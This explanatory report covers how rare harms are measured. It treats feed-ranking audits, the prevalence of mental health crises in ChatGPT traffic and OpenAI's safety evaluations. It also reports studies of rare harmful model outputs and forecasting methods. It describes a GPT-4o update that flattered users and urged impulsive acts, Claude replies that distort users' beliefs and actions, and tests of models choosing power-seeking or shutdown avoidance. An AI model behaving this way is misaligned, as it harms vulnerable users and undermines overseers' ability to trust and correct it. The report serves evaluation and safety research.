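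A ranking also divides attention among the people who write the posts. Researchers can measure this by adding up the weights of the positions that each author's or group's posts occupy. Suppose a feed contains five posts from news outlets and five from activists, and the activists' posts occupy the first five positions. With DCG's weights, the activists get 65% of the exposure from half of the posts.

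One standard of fairness requires each group to get the same average exposure per post. Another requires exposure in proportion to merit, which usually means relevance to the reader. A single ranking often can't make exposure proportional to merit. If two posts have relevance scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the second is 4% less relevant but gets 37% less exposure. Over many users, a platform can correct this by putting the more relevant post first 54% of the time and the other first 46% of the time.

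The result of the test depends on what counts as merit. If merit means predicted engagement, a hostile post that attracts many replies belongs near the top, and the ranking passes. The hospital's risk score passed a similar test when an analyst compared it with costs.

How much a ranking appears to demote an account also depends on the baseline. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, tweets from the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological timelines and only 14 times in the ranked ones. The drop looks severe partly because a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, as news agencies do. A baseline of equal exposure per post would favour them too, but one of equal exposure per author would not.

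Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, went from 151 appearances to 1,387, or about 8% of all the tweets in the ranked timelines. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the audit partly measured a deliberate boost rather than ordinary engagement ranking.

### How far users choose what they see

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that people choose whom to follow and what to click, so a hostile feed reflects their own taste. Some evidence supports this. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not recommendations. People also use ranked feeds more; in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, turning on the ranking raised engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations.

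Users' choice of whom to follow can't fully explain the hostility in the audit, because the chronological timelines came from accounts they had chosen and contained less of it. Users' ratings of individual tweets also give little sign that they preferred the angrier ones, because they were less keen on the political tweets selected by the algorithm than on those in the chronological timelines. They still wanted to see most (56%) of the political tweets that the algorithm selected.

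Clicks are weak evidence of whether people want polarizing posts. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts got no more than other political posts. Moving the polarizing posts down the feed did not significantly change how often people liked or reposted posts, or how long they spent on X.

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings increased time on X by about 20 seconds a day and reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by similar or smaller amounts. Participants reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations). The decline was largest with the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes, so some users may have missed the posts that these rankings replaced or pushed down. Northwestern University (2026) describes another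 experiment, in which a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

The ranking also influences whom people follow. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account after about seven weeks, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The accounts people follow still affect what they see in a chronological feed after the ranking is turned off, so the audit's comparison with chronological timelines may understate how much the algorithm had changed what users saw.

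## Rare mental health crises in chatbot conversations

Most people who write to a chatbot want help with ordinary things such as recipes, homework or code. A tiny share are thinking about suicide, losing touch with reality or coming to depend on the chatbot itself. Their messages form the upper tail of the severity distribution, because a bad reply to one of them could do far more harm than a bad recipe. A company has to search all of its traffic to find these messages, whereas the top posts in a social media feed are easy to find because the ranking model has already sorted them.

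### How many people OpenAI's figures describe

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the table uses that figure to convert shares of users into numbers of people. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did the same for the first two rows.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
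|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show more than one type of sign, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

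OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new shares. If the shares had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning or intent. A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. With 800 million users, 1.2 million a week could be the same people every week or, at the other extreme, 62 million different people over a year.

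To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked clinicians to review the guides, and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. It called the results initial and warned that they might change substantially. It did not publish its detection system's error rates. The estimates describe what users wrote and don't measure how often ChatGPT replied badly.

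### Why rare messages are hard to count

Suppose 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with real signs | 450 | 50 |
| Other messages | 9,995 | 989,505 |

Only 450 of the 10,445 flagged messages are real, or about 4%. This share is the detector's precision, and the share of real cases it catches is its recall. If s is the recall, f is the false alarm rate and p is the base rate (the share of messages that are real cases), then:

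precision = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the messages were real cases. Its precision is low in ordinary traffic because real cases are rare there.

Counting flags would give a share of 1.04%, about twenty times too high. An analyst who knew the detector's error rates could correct for this, but the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the analyst assumed a rate of 1% and it was really 1.04%, the estimate would be 0.095%, almost double the true share. Reviewers can measure precision by reading a sample of flagged messages. Recall is harder to measure, because they would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to find one the detector missed.

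False alarms distort a count of users even more than a count of messages. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. To keep false flags below 0.15% of such users, the false alarm rate would have to be under about 1 in 67,000. Either OpenAI's system must have a far lower false alarm rate than the one in this example, or OpenAI must have checked or corrected its results. OpenAI does not explain which in its post.

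A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, 80% of the messages flagged by both would involve real crises. But both detectors may well wrongly flag the same messages, such as a scene from a novel.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In a billion messages, the first detector would flag more than 10 million. Reviewing them at one message a minute would occupy about 22,000 people for a day. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

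### Tests built from difficult conversations

OpenAI also measured how well ChatGPT replied. Because real crises are so rare, it built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic and used an automated grader to check whether the replies complied with its policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the new tests drew on cases in which existing models had not given ideal replies, so error rates on them do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

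The table compares the GPT-5 model that ChatGPT used in August 2025 with the version that replaced it in October. The last column is OpenAI's estimate of how much less often ChatGPT gave undesired replies in real conversations.

| Topic | August model, complied | October model, complied | Fall in undesired replies, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
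| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

The August model scored low partly because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. A test made from one model's failures can exaggerate its successor's improvement, because the successor may fail in conversations the test doesn't include. The rate of undesired replies fell by 89% on the mental health test, from 73% to 8%, but by an estimated 65% in real conversations.

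The reductions in real conversations also have no stated starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

The OpenAI addendum gives the August model two scores on suicide and self-harm, 87% for conversations about intent and 81% for requests for instructions. Both are above the 77% in the post from the same day, so the two documents probably report results from different tests. Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about such tests beyond the category names.

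An average over categories can hide a decline in one of them. OpenAI later compared its voice model GPT-Live-1 with an older one on six kinds of difficult conversation. The average score rose from 89% to 93%, and the self-harm score rose from 89% to 96%, but the emotional reliance score fell from 88% to 82%.

Measuring real conversations avoids the selection problem but turns up few bad replies. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that these tests have wide error bars for rare bad replies. If 0.05% of messages are sensitive and 2% of the replies to them are bad, a test with a million messages would contain about ten bad replies. A new model that halved the rate would give about five, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

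OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a later approach. OpenAI took a representative set of recent conversations, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and used an automated grader to look for violations. It estimated, for example, that 0.056% of replies might violate its harassment policy. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless replies, those errors could account for most of the 0.056%.

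### How far clinicians agreed

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health conversations. They found that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model, in conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance. All three improvements are smaller than those in the automated scores, but the clinicians used a different baseline.

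OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. How good that agreement is depends on how often they approved of replies. Two clinicians who each approved of half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If each approved of 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, so 71% would be barely better than chance.

A compliance score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that clinicians would approve of 92% of the replies. Their disagreement is less of a problem when comparing models, because random differences in judgement usually make two models look more alike and so are unlikely to have created the improvement. A preference for the new model could have created it if clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and OpenAI does not say whether they did.

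*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports a similar result from an outside test. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, found that the new model performed significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

### Long conversations

Some failures appear only after many messages. A user may mention despair early on and an hour later ask a question that seems harmless on its own but may be dangerous given the earlier message. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because models were likely to fail in them.

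OpenAI later began to simulate users who respond to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of the model's messages that complied with policy.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
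| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Newer models did not always do better. Violations concerning emotional reliance rose from 0.5% of messages with GPT-5.3 to 3.7% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not find this rise statistically significant, which suggests that the test was too small to detect even large changes in rare failures. OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies during its trial with real users and planned to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

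The share of replies that fail doesn't determine the share of conversations that contain a failure. Suppose each simulated conversation about self-harm contains 20 replies, and 91.3% of replies comply. If failures were independent, only 16% of conversations would be free of them. If failures were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, 91% would be free of them, and every reply in the rest would fail.

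In May 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. The post doesn't give the starting share. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That could mean nearly all were good, but if the lowest score is 1, it could also mean that about five in six scored 5 and the rest scored 1.

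OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Instant remained in ChatGPT until newer models replaced it in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in conversations where no single message reveals an intention to cause harm. It also warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the tests and graders have changed.

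### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, six months before it published these figures, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

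The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its safety tests covered questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

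An average rating could easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk and an update makes all of them dislike the chatbot. The overall approval rate would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points, and a half-point rise in approval among everyone else would more than offset that. The rating would be even less useful if at-risk users liked the chatbot agreeing with them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

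It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

Monitoring after release also had a gap. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations.

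### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has studied a related problem in its own chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

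To protect users' privacy, language models did most of the reading. One model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01% to 0.076% |
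| Severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |

At Sharma and colleagues' illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. This share is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill.

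Actual distortion is probably more common than the observed signs suggest, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude did return, and told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a chatbot that behaved the same way but had fewer programmers among its users would have a higher overall rate.

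The classifiers add uncertainty. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but an error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe". If moderate cases were five times as common as severe ones, and the classifier rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, it would add one false severe case for every two real ones. The first model also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

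Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations with signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted.

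This finding supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, since training on such ratings could reward replies that mislead people. It doesn't prove that users preferred those replies, because nobody showed them an alternative, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

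The researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would favour disempowering ones. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they used best-of-n selection, keeping the reply that the reward model scored highest out of up to 32. Choosing from more replies neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones. The reward model therefore didn't favour disempowering replies as much as users' ratings did, but it didn't select against them either.

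### Why prevalence does not show harm

None of these shares shows that a chatbot caused a crisis. In any week, some of 800 million people will be suicidal or psychotic whatever software they use. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The share of users in crisis could be the same whether the chatbot made them worse, helped them or made no difference.

Individual cases are hard to interpret. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts before her death. Her case shows that a chatbot may receive a warning that nobody else does, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without the chatbot.

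Several families have sued OpenAI. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT guided him towards it. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had shown risk factors long before using ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had brought several such cases together in a single California proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

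Court records could show what ChatGPT wrote in these cases and whether its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. They can't be used to check OpenAI's estimates of prevalence, because lawsuits follow serious harm and leave out conversations that ended well. To check those estimates independently, clinicians would have to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, which would require OpenAI's cooperation and strong protection for users' privacy.

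A randomised experiment could provide better evidence of cause, but it would have to be very large. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning each week with one version of a chatbot, and another version raised this to 0.18%, researchers would need about 290,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test, but it would only compare the two versions, not show how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

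## Rare harmful outputs: estimating and forecasting them

OpenAI could look for rare bad replies in ChatGPT's traffic because hundreds of millions of people were already using it. A new model has no traffic to search, and a pre-release test can easily be too small to contain even one rare failure.

Suppose each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A million responses will then contain one harmful response on average. The chance that they contain at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some batches of a million contain two or more and others contain none. Ten million responses are almost certain to contain at least one.

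The one-in-a-million rate is an average over prompts. Each prompt has its own elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. Researchers have worked on how to estimate this probability when it is tiny and how to predict how high it will get among prompts that nobody has tried.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, to five models with publicly available weights. They used the requests as written, with no attempt to trick the models. Each model first gave a single answer to each request, choosing its most probable token at every step. It then gave 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

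| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about five requests when asked each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to more than 230 of them when asked each one 10,000 times. A request can count as a failure in the last column even if the model almost always refuses it. One with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. The column therefore roughly measures how many requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, which matters most if many people send similar requests or if one person can keep trying.

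The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when each gave a single answer per request. Angell and colleagues report that with more samples, Llama-3.1-8B at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B had failed on about 10 percentage points more of the requests.

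Mistakes by the judge could produce a similar pattern. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. But even if all of Olmo-3-7B's failures were false alarms, the judge's false alarm rate would be only about 2 in 100,000, which would affect about 18% of requests. False alarms could explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B only if the judge made many more mistakes on that model's answers.

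### How importance sampling works

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, but with fewer samples, counting harmful answers gives a poor estimate of how rare they are. If the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, a set of 500 samples contains no harmful answers 95% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Most of the remaining sets contain one, which gives an estimate of 1 in 500, twenty times too high.

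Importance sampling avoids this by drawing answers from a second model that is more prone to the failure, then correcting for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the model under test gives answer y to the prompt, and let Q(y) be the probability that the second model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(y) over all harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

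p = Σ P(y) × h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is the average of h(y) × P(y)/Q(y) over answers from the second model. A tester can sample answers from the second model, assign P(y)/Q(y) to each harmful answer and zero to each harmless one, and average the results. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) corrects for how much more often the second model gives each harmful answer.

Suppose the model under test gives harmful answers with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the second model gives the same ones half the time, in the same proportions. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the second model will be harmful, and the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002/500, which is 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 5 million answers to be that precise.

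Real savings are much smaller because the second model changes the mix of harmful answers as well as their number. Suppose the model being tested gives harmful answers of kind A 9 times in 100,000 and of kind B once in 100,000. The second model gives B half the time but A only once in 5,000 answers. A then has a 90% chance of never appearing in 500 samples from the second model. When it doesn't appear, the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, but it will look reliable because it rests on about 250 harmful answers. In most of the other runs, a single example of A makes the estimate about nine times too high. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run will usually give a number that is too low.

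The second model therefore has to be more prone to the failure but otherwise as similar as possible to the model under test. It must also be able to give every harmful answer the original can, or the estimate will leave some out. The ideal second model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one sample would be enough. Nobody can build such a model without already knowing all the harmful answers and their probabilities. Angell and colleagues instead made altered copies of each model and used a tenth of the requests to choose the copy that seemed closest to the ideal.

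### Savings and limits

In their tests, importance sampling generally produced estimates that agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two failures that don't involve harmful requests. On 20 leading questions for each, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage when the failure was rarer.

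The comparison with 10,000 plain samples can't check the smallest estimates. If ten of those samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is a reasonable benchmark. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, plain sampling would find one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. The researchers left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, since there was nothing to compare. But importance sampling can produce estimates far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion. That estimate might be right, or it might be too low because the altered copy missed the most likely kind of harmful answer.

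The method requires access to the model's weights, both to make the altered copy and to calculate the probability of each answer. Outside testers usually have that access only when the weights are public. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason step by step before answering. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to longer conversations, which would require simulating what users write next, but they did not test this.

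Drawing more samples doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. When harmful outputs are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make the estimate much too high, as with detectors for rare mental health crises. Harmful outputs that the judge misses make the estimate too low.

A precise estimate for one wording of a request may be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings had a probability of zero, the average over all 26 wordings would be about 1%, more than 80,000 times the original estimate.

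The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, as does the highest score from a reward model. The exaggeration seems to have been limited here, because plain sampling on the worst rewordings produced harmful answers about as often as estimated. Predicting how a model will behave in use therefore requires sampling over wordings as well as answers.

### Drawing a line through the ten worst prompts

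A developer can test thousands of prompts, but users may send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast the worst of the untested prompts from the worst of the tested ones. Eight of the ten researchers worked at Anthropic.

The method starts with the distribution of elicitation probabilities across prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that 1 in n prompts reach or exceed. With 1,000 test prompts, a developer can measure Q(100) fairly well and Q(1,000) roughly. Q(100,000) is about the highest elicitation probability to expect among 100,000 prompts, and 1,000 prompts are too few to measure it directly.

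To extend the data, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, but it has no upper or lower limit. Any forecast of the score therefore converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

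log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The forecast uses the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ and a is negative. Ordinary least squares on the ten highest scores in the test gives a and b. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score for the top 1 in n prompts, −(log n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts that score back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 999 prompts and ranks them by elicitation probability. The tenth highest represents the top 1 in 100 and has a probability of 1 in a million. The highest represents the top 1 in 1,000 and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The eight prompts ranked between them lie on the line connecting these two points. The last three rows of the table are forecasts.

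| Prompts | Elicitation score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the score, which in this example cuts −log p by a third. No tested prompt fails more than once in 10,000 responses, but by this forecast a million prompts would probably include one that fails about 7% of the time.

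The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of a set of random values follows one of three types of distribution as the set grows. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is straight on this scale. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to this type. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect that they do, an analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, and otherwise rely on how well the forecasts work.

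The same line gives forecasts of three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response is harmful when the model answers each of n prompts once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

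The aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared these with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The models tested were two older versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models.

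Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

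The researchers compared their method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and reads the extreme values off its tail. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude and hardly improved with larger tests. It also underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model look safe to release. The line's errors were also smaller on average, which suggests that its lower rate of underestimates was not simply the result of always guessing high.

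The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the line's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was between 3.3 and 4.0. Most prompts lie in the middle of the distribution and largely determine the shape of the bell curve, so a curve that fits them well can still be badly wrong about the most dangerous prompts.

Most of these tests used a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence. The researchers could find this with a single calculation instead of sampling many answers. It understates the elicitation probability, because a model could convey the same information with different wording. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled answers and checked each one for a keyword that indicated harmful information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75%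 of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The error was smaller partly because 100 answers per prompt can't reveal a probability much below 1%, which left less room for the forecasts and the true values to differ.

Importance sampling could replace the fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used their estimates this way on the 7,725 rewordings, taking 30% as a test set and predicting the chance that the worst of the remaining 70% would exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but this was a fairly easy test. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the larger set also appeared in the test set in different wording. The larger set was also little more than twice the size of the smaller one, whereas Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 900 times as many prompts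 as they had tested.

Jones and colleagues also made forecasts about ordinary use. They wrote system prompts for 100,000 imaginary applications and asked Claude multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned option more likely than not, the average error was 0.19 for their method and 0.28 for the baseline. The method's advantage was modest in these cases, where a developer would most need a forecast.

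Another experiment used forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 54% from always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Where the straight line fails

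With only ten data points, the highest has a large influence on the forecast. In the example with 999 prompts, suppose the highest elicitation probability had been 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 and the other nine had stayed the same. The forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 prompts would have risen from 1.7% to 14%. A different random sample of test prompts could easily make that much difference.

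A larger problem is that the tested prompts may not include the most dangerous kind. If one prompt in 1,000 is of that kind, a test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts in use would contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them describes only the scores of ordinary prompts.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. Their score was based on the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They used 44 prompts for each forecast and tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some numbers of prompts. Where the forecast was worst, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending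 on the model. The error did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

The tiny test sets probably explain part of the contrast with the earlier results, since Jones and colleagues also did worse with fewer prompts. The score covers only the first word of a response, and reporting each model's worst case exaggerates the usual error. But the real prompts were probably also more varied than prompts that one model had written from a single set of instructions. In one example with 250 test prompts and a line fitted to the 50 highest scores, the forecast was still too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, though the researchers had chosen that example to show a large error.

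They divide the forecast error into three parts:

- **Noise from having few points.** With ten points, this pushes the forecast up on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. It may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.
- **Curvature.** If high scores become rare more slowly than the line assumes, the forecast is too low. If they become rare faster, it is too high.
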